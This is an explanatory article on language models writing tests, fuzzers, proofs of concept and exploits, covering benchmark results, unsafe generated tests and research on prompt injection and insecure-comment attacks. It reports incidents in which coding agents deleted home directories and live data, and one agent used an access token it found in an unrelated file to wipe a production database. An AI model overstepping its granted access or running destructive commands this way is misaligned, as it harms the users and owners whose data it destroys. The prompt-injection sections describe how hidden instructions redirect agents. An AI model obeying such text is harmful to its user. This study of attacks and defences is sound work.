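# Test data and attack payloads generated by language models in software security

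## Tests, payloads and exploits written by language models

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking what it does. Security testing looks for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a program, read its secrets or take over the machine it runs on. For decades people wrote the inputs by hand, or wrote programs to produce them. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now do much of this work. Their output ranges from unit tests (short checks that one function returns the right answer) to complete attacks on widely used software.

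Most tests, payloads and exploits written by language models are useful only when somebody runs them. An attack can look right and do nothing, and reading an image file's bytes is a poor way to learn whether it will crash a viewer. Running the attack or opening the file usually gives the answer in seconds. But it also lets the model's output act on a real computer, which raises most of the safety questions about generated tests.

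### From test input to exploit

A program that opens image files can illustrate all the terms. An image file begins with a header, a few bytes that contain the picture's width and height. The pixel data follow. The parser is the part of the program that reads these bytes and builds the picture in memory.

| Material | What it is | For the image program |
|---|---|---|
| Test input | Data, or a sequence of calls, that a tester gives a program to see how it behaves | A picture four pixels wide and four high, which should load as sixteen pixels |
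| Fuzzing seed | A test input from which a fuzzer makes variants | The same small picture, before the fuzzer alters some of its bytes |
| Input generator | A program that produces test inputs in any quantity | A script that writes images of random size and colour, each with a correct header |
| Harness | The small program that feeds test inputs to the code under test | A few lines that take some bytes, call the parser on them and exit |
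| Payload | The part of an input that produces the attacker's intended effect | The bytes in a hostile image that would make the viewer open a private file; the rest is ordinary picture |
| Proof of concept (PoC) | An input or script that shows a vulnerability is real by triggering it | An image whose header overstates its size, so that the parser reads past the end of its memory and crashes |
| Exploit | A working attack that turns a vulnerability into a chosen effect | A finished image that makes the viewer open the private file when somebody looks at it |

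The boundaries between these categories are less sharp than a table suggests. The image with the false header is an ordinary test input until somebody tries it on a parser that has the flaw, and then it becomes a PoC. People in the field also use the terms loosely, and many write "proof-of-concept exploit" when they may mean either a PoC or an exploit.

A PoC that crashes a program shows only that the program accessed memory it shouldn't have. To turn that crash into an exploit that can, for example, read a private file, an attacker has to control which memory the program accesses and what that memory contains, and then get past the defences of the operating system or browser. Many flaws that crash a program never yield an exploit.

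Every kind of material also needs an oracle, the rule or program that decides whether a test passed or an attack succeeded. The oracle for the four-by-four picture can be a comparison with the number sixteen. For the PoC it is the right kind of crash, and for the exploit it is evidence that the private file's contents leaked.

### Fuzzing, by hand and by model

Fuzzing means running a program on many automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. The Fuzzing Book, an online textbook, traces it to a thunderstorm in the fall of 1988. Barton Miller, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was connected to the university's computer over a telephone line when noise from the storm garbled the input and crashed the programs at both ends. He then had students build a generator of random characters and use it to test as many Unix utilities as they could. About a third of the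 utilities crashed, hung or failed in some other way.

Random input seldom gets far into a modern program. An image parser, for example, rejects a file whose first bytes are wrong, so nearly every random file makes the parser run the same few lines of code. Testers therefore measure coverage, meaning which parts of the code a run reached. They usually count it in branches, the alternative paths at each decision in the program. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs, picks one as a seed, changes some of its bytes and runs the program on this variant. It adds the variant to the pool only if the variant reaches a branch that no earlier input reached.

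A program can read the wrong memory without crashing or showing any other visible sign, so testers compile it with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around memory operations and stops the program with a detailed report when a check fails. AddressSanitizer, a common one, makes programs run about half as fast. Researchers at Google and the company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that let outsiders read secrets from the memory of web servers, by running the faulty library with a sanitizer and sending it many fuzzed commands.

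In fuzzing, language models mainly write harnesses, also called fuzz drivers, and input generators. A good generator can far outperform byte-flipping when inputs must follow strict rules. A compiler, for instance, rejects almost any text that is not a valid program. But such generators take people a long time to write, and each works for only one target. Vikram (2026), in *Fuzzing with Agents?*, tested whether a coding agent could write them instead. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a shell and reading their results. Given a terminal and the target's source code, this agent wrote a generator, ran it, examined the output and revised the generator.

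Two of the three set-ups also gave the agent a report on individual decisions in the target's code. One target was a compiler for a typed subset of Python, with a branch that runs only if a program adds two lists with different element types. In one round, 24 of the 822 inputs that reached that decision took the branch, which marked it as one to work on.

The agents' generators reached more branches than human-written ones on six of seven Java targets, by 11 to 21 percent on average, and the difference was statistically significant on four of the six. Adding coverage-guided mutation typically raised coverage by less than 3 percent. The detailed reports helped generators improve from round to round, but the plain agent without them finished at about the same level, so most of the gain seems to come from the model's first reading of the source code. Coverage is an imperfect measure of bug finding,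 since a generator can reach a branch thousands of times without triggering the bug in it. Still, on most targets the model took over writing the generators, the most laborious part of this kind of fuzzing, without losing coverage.

### The generation loop

Whether the product is a unit test or an exploit, the work goes round the same loop.

1. The software around the model assembles the context, meaning all the text the model has in front of it when it generates, whoever wrote that text. It holds the user's request and usually source code, documentation, a bug report, perhaps notes from an earlier session.
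2. The model writes something: say, a script that produces an image with an overstated width.
3. The agent runs the script and feeds the image to the parser, preferably in a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can read, change and contact.
4. An oracle decides the outcome. The sanitizer reports a bad read, or the parser exits normally.
5. The result goes back into the context, and the model tries again.

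The fifth step separates current practice from asking a chatbot for test code. In *CyberGym*, a large benchmark of security skill (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), agents could make repeated attempts and received the program's exit code and printed output after each one. *Teaching OpenAI 5.5 to Hunt Memory Corruption Bugs*, an account by the security company Netskope of its own team's work, gives an idea of what a model does with such results. The team found the model good at rebuilding an out-of-date harness to fit the current version of a program and at turning suspicious memory handling into a minimal PoC. The model could also use a debugger's output to check whether it had guessed the cause of a crash correctly. It worked best when the team gave it a narrow part of the system that they could inspect.

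Text from outsiders can enter the loop at steps 1 and 5. At step 1 it is part of the assembled context, as a comment in somebody else's code, a stranger's bug report or the manual of a downloaded library. At step 5 it is part of the returned result, because much of that result comes from the program or website under test, whose owner may be hostile. In both cases the text may contain a prompt injection, which is a set of instructions hidden in content the model reads and then follows as if its user had given them. An attacker can also act earlier through data poisoning, which means planting material in training data or a stored source so that a model later produces what the attacker wants.

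The model's output can first do harm outside the loop at step 3, when it is run. Until then it is text in a file. Once run, it can delete folders or send data to other machines, even if nobody intended it to. In one exercise, The Fuzzing Book calculates that a random string passed to a program that deletes files has between a two and three in a thousand chance of deleting everything in the folder or on the disk. Fuzzers make millions of such tries, and the book advises running them in an environment that can be reset at will.

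### Who uses generated tests and attacks

In the most ordinary use, developers ask language models for unit tests alongside new code. Researchers have a benchmark for this, SWT-bench, in which an agent reads a codebase and a problem description and writes tests that confirm a known fix.

Open-source fuzzing services, of which Google's OSS-Fuzz is the best known, work on a larger scale. Wang and colleagues report that OSS-Fuzz has found over 13,000 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 projects since 2016. For each vulnerability, it produces a proof of concept (PoC), reports the flaw to the developers and keeps checking until the fix works. Such a service needs at least one harness per project, so models that write harnesses are clearly useful to it.

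Security engineers use language models to look for flaws and to prove that they exist. OpenAI describes a pipeline that the security firm Trail of Bits used on open-source projects. The pipeline starts from old, published vulnerabilities, searches other code for similar mistakes and passes the candidates to further agents, which discard duplicates and likely false alarms. Engineers then confirm the strongest findings by hand. Penetration testers, whom a system's owner hires to try to break into it, want much the same help, but they usually attack a running service, often without its source code.

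AI evaluators are a newer group. To learn how dangerous its model would be in the wrong hands, a laboratory has the model write attacks and counts how many work. Among other tests, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports four of this kind, including one on flaws in the Firefox browser and one on OSS-Fuzz projects.

### How able current models are

CyberGym is the most frequently cited benchmark for writing PoCs. It contains 1,507 vulnerabilities from 188 open-source projects, all of which OSS-Fuzz found and developers later fixed. In the main setting, Level 1, the agent receives the source code from before the fix, a program built from it, and a short description of the flaw's type, cause and approximate location. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. For an image parser, the description might mention a width that the code fails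 to check, and the answer would be an image file.

The oracle runs that input on the versions of the program from just before and just after the fix. An attempt counts only if the sanitizer reports a crash in the old version and none in the new one. An input that crashes the program for an unrelated reason will normally crash both versions, and so fail. Other levels change how much the agent knows. At Level 0 it gets the code with no description. At Level 2 it also gets a trace of the original crash, and at Level 3 it sees the fix itself, as an attacker studying a new security update would.

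Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that a human expert needs about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. When their benchmark launched in June 2025, the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4, completed 17.9 percent of the tasks. GPT-5, added later, reached 22.0 percent with its reasoning mode on. Some attempts triggered flaws other than the ones they were meant to reproduce. Including those from a separate open-ended search, the agents found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities.

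Scores then rose fast. The security company depthfirst, which argues for moving to other tests in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, reports there that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached 83.1 percent in April 2026. CyberMaterial reported 85.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber that June. In August TrendAI (2026) announced 97 percent, nearly four points above the previous leader. Its entry combined seven models from four providers, so the score is hard to compare with a single model's.

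Differences of a few points near the top of the scale mean little. depthfirst found that some of the remaining failures came from limits of the test set-up or from descriptions that did not match the fix, and suggests that a gap between 90 and 95 percent may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than skill. The benchmark is also narrow. It covers memory errors in C and C++ programs, and at Level 1 the agent knows that a flaw exists and roughly where. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor with 920 vulnerabilities, in which the agent has to find the flaw, prove it and write the fix. The Level 1 scores do show that the best systems can now routinely turn a written description of a memory flaw into a working PoC.

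Language models became able to write exploits later, and the improvement was abrupt. Anthropic had its models try to build exploits from flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the later Claude Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a perfect score for GPT-6 Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that start from a known flaw and end in a full exploit. Because models may have been trained on such published flaws, OpenAI also tested Astra on two new benchmarks.

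The largest result so far comes from OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026), which describes a pipeline that found flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, then validated them and wrote patches. One run dealt with 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million, and *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost per flaw at about $1,280.

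Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives a rough measure of how often a model can get from a PoC to an exploit. It reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, a little over half. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model with the same software around it, managed 166. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym, where agents have to extend a triggering input into a working exploit.

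Models do worse when they are given less to start with. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an outside evaluator's tests on real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top "elite" class. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* is closer to a penetration test, because agents attack 100 practice websites and programming interfaces with no source code or hints. In late November 2026, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. This probably understates what models can do, because Anthropic's stronger Mythos models were not entered and a site counts as solved only when the agent proves all four stages of the attack. None of these results can be converted into a likelihood of real attacks, a limitation that *Cyber-Capable AI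 Agents* (2026) attributes to all benchmarks of this kind.

Developers also withhold some of their models' capabilities from some users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) places Astra at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, if suitably equipped, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them without human guidance. At launch, though, the general release refused to write proof-of-concept exploits, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small group of approved customers. Anthropic splits access in a similar way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity requests, while organisations doing security work have to apply for Mythos.

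## What makes a generated test dangerous to run

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their strongest models to keep working attacks away from people who would misuse them. These limits do not protect a developer whose ordinary unit test deletes the wrong folder. Because no attack is involved, searching for attackers or hostile code would not prevent the deletion either.

### Malicious, unsafe and invalid

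A malicious payload, like the one in the hostile image file, is meant to do harm, while an unsafe test does harm by accident. The harm is a side effect, which is any change a run makes beyond returning its result. For example, a test of an image editor's save function is unsafe if it saves its four-by-four picture over a real photograph. An invalid test may be harmless, but it doesn't show what its author wanted to know.

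The *Quickstart* guide for Pynguin, a tool that generates Python unit tests, contains a nearly invalid example. The function under test takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. One generated test passes it a blank object, the number −2898 and an empty value, and checks that it returns "Scalene triangle". The test passes because the function does return that answer. It would detect a later change in the function's behaviour, but it is no evidence that the function classifies triangles correctly.

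These faults are independent. A penetration tester's exploit carries a payload designed to do harm, but it can be safe and informative when run on an isolated copy of the target. A correct test of a function that empties a database can still delete a company's customer records if it runs against the wrong database. A PoC that crashes a program for a reason unrelated to the vulnerability is invalid, and whether it is also unsafe depends on where it runs.

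### Unsafe tests before language models

Unsafe tests are much older than ChatGPT. In 2012 Fraser and Arcuri, in *Sound Empirical Evidence in Software Testing*, measured how often a test generator provokes potentially harmful operations when it meets ordinary software. Earlier work had largely avoided the question. Of the 44 evaluations they surveyed, 17 used only container classes, such as lists, which hold data in memory and don't deal with files or networks. (A class is a unit of Java code that groups some data with the functions, called methods, that act on it.)

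To avoid choosing convenient programs, they drew projects at random from the 48,109 tagged as Java on SourceForge, then the most popular host for open-source software. Many were empty and some would not compile, so they went through 321 to get 100 usable projects, which contained 8,784 classes in total.

The test generator EvoSuite writes random sequences of method calls, runs them and records which branches they reach. It then alters and recombines the best sequences and runs the results. It therefore executes the code under test repeatedly, with arguments that nobody chose, before anyone has seen a test. Reviewing the finished tests would come too late to prevent any damage these runs cause.

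For this reason the researchers ran everything under a security manager, a part of Java that can block potentially harmful operations. They allowed only three kinds of request, which most code needs to run: reading properties (settings), loading classes, and reflection, by which a program inspects its own structure. The manager blocked all other requests and logged them. EvoSuite spent up to two minutes on each class and repeated the search ten times. One class could trigger several kinds of request, so the shares below overlap.

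| Refused request | Share of classes | Average branch coverage of those classes | A common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 71% | 41% | Reading or writing files, including settings files |
| Runtime operation | 52% | 49% | Loading a library that draws windows and buttons |
| Network permission | 49% | 51% | Building an invalid web address |
| Opening a network connection | 6.1% | 39% | Another class that the test had to use |
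| None | 9.3% | 90% | |

A refused request would not necessarily have done damage. Before EvoSuite can call a method, it has to build the method's arguments, which often means calling other classes, and one of those may be what accesses the disk. The count for file access also combines reading a settings file with deleting a folder. Most of the network requests came from malformed addresses, and the researchers could not tell how many were real attempts to reach something. Other refused requests were plainly undesirable during a test, such as those to shut down the Java virtual machine, stop threads, queue print jobs or replace the security manager.

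Fraser and Arcuri also report that, with the security manager switched off, EvoSuite filled the file system with randomly named files. For several classes, it had passed random strings to methods that used them as file names. This was more of a nuisance than a serious problem. The study shows that generated tests for ordinary code very often reach outside the program and could cause serious harm, but it doesn't measure how often they do.

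Blocking these operations reduces branch coverage. Classes that triggered no refusals averaged 90 percent, compared with 48 percent for the whole sample. The security manager does not explain the whole gap, since the classes with the highest coverage were also the smallest. But a method that cannot open a file usually cannot run the code that uses it, which gives testers a reason to loosen the restrictions.

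Diffblue sells a Java test generator called Cover. By default, Cover can read any file but can write or delete files only in limited places, and it cannot use the network or start other programs. Customers can turn these limits off to get more tests, but the documentation lists data loss, both on the machine running Cover and on remote machines, among the possible consequences.

Pynguin runs the code under test and everything it imports, directly or indirectly, and nothing stops that code from wiping the disk. Pynguin's developers know of no direct Python counterpart to Java's security manager. The tool will not start until the user sets a variable, to any value, whose name indicates awareness of the danger. This step provides no protection by itself, but it makes the user stop once before running unknown code. The guide recommends running such code in an isolated container.

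### When data acts as code

EvoSuite's random strings had an effect only because a method turned them into file names. The same test data can have different effects in different programs, so its safety depends on every program that will read it. The clearest example is data that reaches an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written as text, which shells, databases and web browsers all contain. If a test builds a database command by inserting a customer's name directly into the command's text, a name that contains database syntax can change what the command does.

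OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, covers this problem in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, its category for systems that pass a model's output to other components without sufficient checks. The examples include output that goes straight into a shell, output that a browser runs as a script, and file paths that are built from a model's text and may lead outside the intended folder. In one scenario, a chat feature turns users' requests into database queries. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the application runs it.

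The standard remedy for databases is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the value separately so that the database never interprets the value as part of the command. More generally, OWASP advises developers to treat a model like any other user of the system and check its output. It also distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means trusting a model's answers more than their accuracy deserves. Running an unsafe test on a live machine is close to improper output handling, and believing an invalid test is a form of overreliance.

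A single import line, which tells a program to load a library, can also make a generated test dangerous. Models sometimes mistakenly name libraries that do not exist, and an attacker can then publish malware under the invented name. OWASP warns that developers may download these infected packages.

Some programs can run instructions from a file even though they are not interpreters. The image with the overstated width is harmless as long as no program reads it. But a team may have a triage tool that sorts crash reports by opening each attached file and recording what goes wrong. If the tool uses the flawed parser, it will crash, and if the file is a finished exploit, the payload will run with the tool's permissions. Opening the folder that contains the image can have the same effect, because many file managers read each image to draw a thumbnail.

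Language models add a risk because they may follow instructions in the test data they read. For example, a team testing whether its customer-service chatbot obeys instructions hidden in customers' messages might write such messages and store them with its other test data. The test program handles them as plain text. Months later, a coding agent fixing something else might search the same folder and read the messages into its context. A model takes in instructions and data as one stream of text, so the agent may follow a sentence that the testers wrote for a different system, even though no outsider planted it. Unless the team has labelled the messages, nothing in the file identifies them as test data.

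### A test that deletes a folder

A generated test might call a function that takes a folder's name and deletes the folder with everything in it, then check that the folder is gone. Diffblue uses much the same example in its documentation and warns that the name may be that of a real directory. The danger depends mainly on the name the test passes and the access the test has when it runs.

There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible names of eight lower-case letters. If the disk held a thousand folders with such names in the right place, a random name would have about a one in 209 million chance of hitting one. The function will almost always find nothing to delete and return an error. The test is then safe but weak, because it runs only the branch for missing folders and never the code that deletes anything. The main risk with random names comes from very short ones, since a single character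 can stand for the current folder or the whole disk. This is why The Fuzzing Book gives much higher odds for random strings.

When a test needs a folder path, a language model tends to write one that a developer might use, such as the project's output folder or a documents folder under the user's own name, rather than a string of random letters. It has learned from training where operating systems usually keep files, and its context often contains real paths from configuration files, error messages or earlier search results. The folder it names therefore probably exists. If so, the function runs to the end and deletes the folder, the test covers the code that matters, and the oracle reports a pass.

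Inputs generated by a language model pass the first checks that stop most random inputs. This makes the test informative but also dangerous, because the program will act on values that pass. A realistic e-mail address may belong to a person, who then receives the test message, and a well-formed customer number may match a real customer.

The same knowledge can make a test safer. A competent programmer would have the test create a temporary folder, put a dummy file in it and delete that file. Models have learned this convention, and when they follow it the test is both safe and valid, which it can't be with a random string. Older tools also use more than random values. Pynguin collects constants from the code under test, so its tests' arguments could include a real path that a programmer typed into a module.

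If the folder is in a company's cloud storage, the function has to send a credential, such as a password or an access token, with its request. Without a valid credential, the server refuses the request and the folder name hardly matters. With a live credential, a test that uses a realistic name can reach the company's data. Diffblue calls data loss "likely" when a test invokes methods that change data and happen to hold live credentials. It rates many of the dangers as relatively low for a web application in an automated pipeline with no access to the production systems that customers use. It adds that nobody can predict the exact risk, because so much depends on the application. A developer's own terminal is often a bad place to run such a test because it tends to hold the credentials the developer uses every day.

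This account of what realistic values change is inferred from how the tools work. To check it properly, someone would have to run model-written and random tests on the same functions in a disposable environment and count what each kind destroyed.

### Cleanup steps that destroyed real data

In August 2026 a generated test did almost exactly what the folder example describes. The developer Sebastien Guillemot described it in a series of posts, reprinted in *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026). Coding agents kept filling his disk with temporary files, so he asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own temporary space that would empty itself. He told the model that the resulting script was over-complicated, and Fable began an unrequested critical review of its own design. The review triggered Anthropic's safety classifier twice, and each time the system switched to a weaker model, ending with Claude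 Opus 4.8.

Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside the temporary folder could point to files elsewhere, and that a careless cleanup might follow the link and delete them. It wrote a deletion script that was supposed to work only inside the temporary folder. To prove that the script would refuse any other target, it ran it on Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files, but the script didn't refuse.

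Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports a loss of 700 gigabytes and a week's work, and attributes the failure to a variable collision in the script. Guillemot recovered much of the data, partly from GitHub, which also held many of the files, and partly from fragments that another agent pieced together from the disk. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to a weaker model may have contributed, which is possible but hard to judge from one case.

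The test was badly designed, whichever model wrote it. A test of a safeguard is most useful when the safeguard is broken, but in that case this test would destroy the home directory. A dummy folder outside the temporary space would have revealed the same error without doing any harm.

Links caused a second large loss in September. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which draws on Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026), reports that an agent was repairing software that analyses historical stock-options data. The job included rebuilding a testing environment that contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them into the live working files and deleted about 48,000 of those files in under two minutes. It also irrecoverably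 damaged the project's Git repository, which stores the history of the code. The French report *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* adds that the agent had written the faulty cleanup script itself. Like Guillemot's story, this one rests on the developer's own account.

Smaller mistakes have had similar results. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a case in which an agent's command to delete several project folders, including one for tests, accidentally listed the user's home directory too. The command deleted most of what was on the user's Mac. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that in August 2026 an agent mistook a home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it.

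A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, tried to delete a small temporary folder and apparently deleted the entire workspace. The command had passed through two shells, which interpreted it before it reached the deletion program. The user's best guess is that one of them misread or lost the folder's name, so the deletion applied to the workspace instead. If so, the agent had named the right folder, and a reader who checked its command might have seen nothing wrong.

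In nearly all of these cases, the damage came from the work around a test or some other temporary task, rather than from the check itself. An older generator such as EvoSuite calls the methods of the program under test and can do only what those methods do. An agent with a shell also sets up the environment, writes cleanup scripts and fixes whatever goes wrong, and any of these steps can delete things that the program under test would never touch.

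An agent can acquire live credentials that nobody gave it, as happened at PocketOS, a small software company. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the company's founder, Jer Crane, gave an agent a routine task in a staging environment, a practice copy of the live system. When a credential didn't match, the agent looked for a way around the problem and found an access token in an unrelated file. Ticong's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’* (2026), drawing on Crane's own post, reports that the agent used the token to delete a live database volume and its backups. Assigning the task in staging didn't protect the live system because the agent could reach a credential for it.

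These incidents show that current agents can destroy real data during routine work, even without hostile input. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because the press covered them for being spectacular, and nobody counts the many cleanups that must go well.

Alexey Grigorev's agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, his course platform, while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* notes that none of the precautions Grigorev has taken since then changed the agent. He made more backups in more places, began testing every day that he could restore them, and turned on deletion protection for the systems the agent works on.

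## Hostile instructions in the material a model reads

Nobody intended the deletions in those accidents, but an attacker may be able to cause similar ones deliberately without breaking into the developer's machine or tampering with the model. A few sentences can be enough if the attacker leaves them where a coding agent will read them, such as in a code comment, a bug report or an error message.

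### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and data poisoning

In a prompt injection, the attacker is an outsider. Suppose a developer asks an agent to write tests for an image parser, and a stranger has added a comment to the parser's code telling AI tools to leave out tests of very wide pictures. The attack works if the agent leaves out those tests because of the comment, and the victim is the developer, who didn't ask for them to be left out. The attack fails if the agent ignores the comment or mentions it to the developer.

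In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model into producing something its maker trained it to refuse, such as a working browser exploit. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026) point out in *Hidden in the Comments* that this gives the model a clear cue, because the request is for something openly forbidden. A planted request for code with a security flaw gives the model a much weaker cue to refuse, because flawed code looks like any other code.

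A model that resists prompt injection won't necessarily refuse malicious requests, and vice versa. In September 2026 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, but it did at least as well as Claude Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test Anthropic reported.

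The terms for these attacks are not standardized. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and "indirect" for instructions hidden in material that a tool supplies. Only OpenAI's figures for indirect attacks therefore cover instructions that strangers hide in comments and bug reports.

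Data poisoning alters training data or a stored source, whereas a prompt injection changes only what is in the context during one task. A hostile code comment is an injection when an agent reads it, and it becomes poisoning if a company later trains a model on that code and the model learns the behavior. An injection stops working once the text leaves the context, but any code the model wrote before then stays in the project.

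### Why a model obeys a stranger

A model's context is a single stream of text, which the surrounding software divides into labeled roles. The system prompt contains the product developer's standing rules. Other roles contain the user's messages, the model's own reasoning and replies, and tool output, which is whatever a file, website or program returned. The roles are supposed to carry different amounts of authority, and a model should use tool output as information but not follow instructions in it.

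These labels record how a piece of text reached the model, not who wrote it. When an agent opens the parser's source file, a single tool result contains both the maintainer's comments and a stranger's. If the developer pastes in a snippet from a forum, the stranger's words carry the user's label. A coding agent also cannot ignore every instruction outside the user's messages, because projects keep their build steps and testing conventions in files, and developers expect an agent to follow them.

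Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds. If so, a model follows a command in a web page because the command reads like something a user would write, and even a correct label for the text's source may have little effect.

To test the idea, they built role probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model is assigning to each piece of text. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, wrapping the same passages in each of five role labels. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only what the labels did to the model's internal state.

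The researchers then gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a short conversation about gardening and used the probe to estimate how likely the model's reasoning passages were to be reasoning. The probability averaged 85 percent with the correct labels, 83 percent with no labels, and 85 percent when they labelled the entire conversation as the user's. In that last case, the probe gave only a 2 percent probability that the same passages came from the user.

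An injection against an agent is usually text that sounds like a user but arrives as tool output. The researchers imitated this with 200 real conversations and four models. Although the labels marked the users' text as tool output, the probes gave it a 76 to 88 percent probability of being a user's and at most a 20 percent probability of being a tool's.

They also tested whether the confusion predicts an agent's behaviour. They took one command, to send a private file to an outside server, framed it in 212 ways, and hid it in web pages that an agent had to summarise. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command registered least strongly as user text and 70 percent when it registered most strongly.

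That correlation has other possible explanations, since a framing that makes a command sound like the user's might also make it more persuasive in some other way. A separate experiment provides better evidence of cause and effect. Planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning succeeded 61 percent of the time, but only 10 percent after another model reworded it and kept the argument. Ye and colleagues probed only open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so their account may fit the largest commercial models less well.

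A common precaution is to add a rule to the system prompt telling the model to distrust outside content. The probes also showed that passages registered less strongly as system text the further into the system prompt they appeared, whatever their label. A warning at the end of a long list of rules may therefore have less effect than its author expects.

### Insecure comments in code completion

Munir and colleagues measured how often models write vulnerable code when asked to in a comment. They tested ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, each with 3 to 13 billion parameters. Four were base models, which have learned only to continue text. The other six had also gone through instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to carry out requests.

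For the attack condition, the researchers used 700 small, unfinished web application functions written in Python with the Flask framework. Each function handled a visitor's request and could pass the visitor's input to a sensitive operation, such as querying a database or opening a file. A comment at the unfinished spot described an insecure way to complete the function. The functions covered ten common kinds of weakness, including database commands and file paths built from unchecked input. For comparison, every model also completed 700 ordinary Python tasks whose comments asked for nothing harmful.

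Each model wrote one completion per task. Five detectors then examined each completion, including Bandit, which scans Python code for known bad patterns, and a small language model acting as a judge. A completion counted as vulnerable if any detector reported a weakness of medium severity or above.

When the models were attacked, 77.4 to 92.3 percent of their completions were vulnerable, depending on the model, compared with 1.7 to 5.1 percent in the ordinary tasks. Detectors rated 86 to 91 percent of the vulnerable completions as high or critical severity.

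The study reports the change both in percentage points and as a ratio, but the ratio can be misleading. For Granite-4.0-H-Micro, an IBM model, the vulnerable share rose from 1.7 to 84.1 percent under attack. That is a factor of 49, the largest in the study, because Granite's share on the ordinary tasks was so low. Seven of the other nine models wrote vulnerable code more often than Granite did under attack.

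Instruction-tuned models were slightly less susceptible than their base models in all three cases where the researchers could compare them, by 2.7, 3.7 and 8.1 percentage points, even though tuning trains models to follow instructions. Model size made no clear difference. The largest model, CodeLlama-13B, had nearly the lowest rate, at 77.6 percent, and a 3-billion-parameter base model had the highest. Moving the comment to another part of the file did not prevent the effect.

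One of the five detectors used hand-written patterns that might have matched the requested weaknesses too closely. Without it, the rate under attack fell considerably, to between 62 and 79 percent for eight models and roughly 46 to 54 percent for the other two, but remained far above the rates for ordinary tasks.

The headline figures are weak evidence of how often a planted comment would succeed in a real project, because the prompt told the model to complete every part of the code that such a comment marked. When the model followed the comment, it was also doing what its user had asked. The experiment did not test the harder case, in which the comment is in somebody else's file and the user asks for something different. The results are better evidence that small models will write insecure code on request than that they treat a stranger's instructions as their user's.

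The two sets of tasks differ in more than the comment. Every attack task was a web function with a visitor's input close to something sensitive, while most of the ordinary tasks gave the model little chance to create a vulnerability. Munir and colleagues acknowledge that their ratios of 17 to 49 combine the effect of the comment with that of the difference in tasks. Separating the two would require giving a model the same unfinished function twice, once with the insecure comment and once with a harmless one.

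Finally, the researchers tested bare models, not deployed assistants, which add system prompts, rules for choosing context and sometimes filters on suggestions. They also left out the large commercial models. They do give one example from July 2026 in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model, refused an insecure request but carried out the same request when it appeared as a comment in unfinished code, though a single example can't show how common this is.

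### Attacks on frontier agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that tested stronger models. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with support from several AI laboratories and the British and American government AI institutes.

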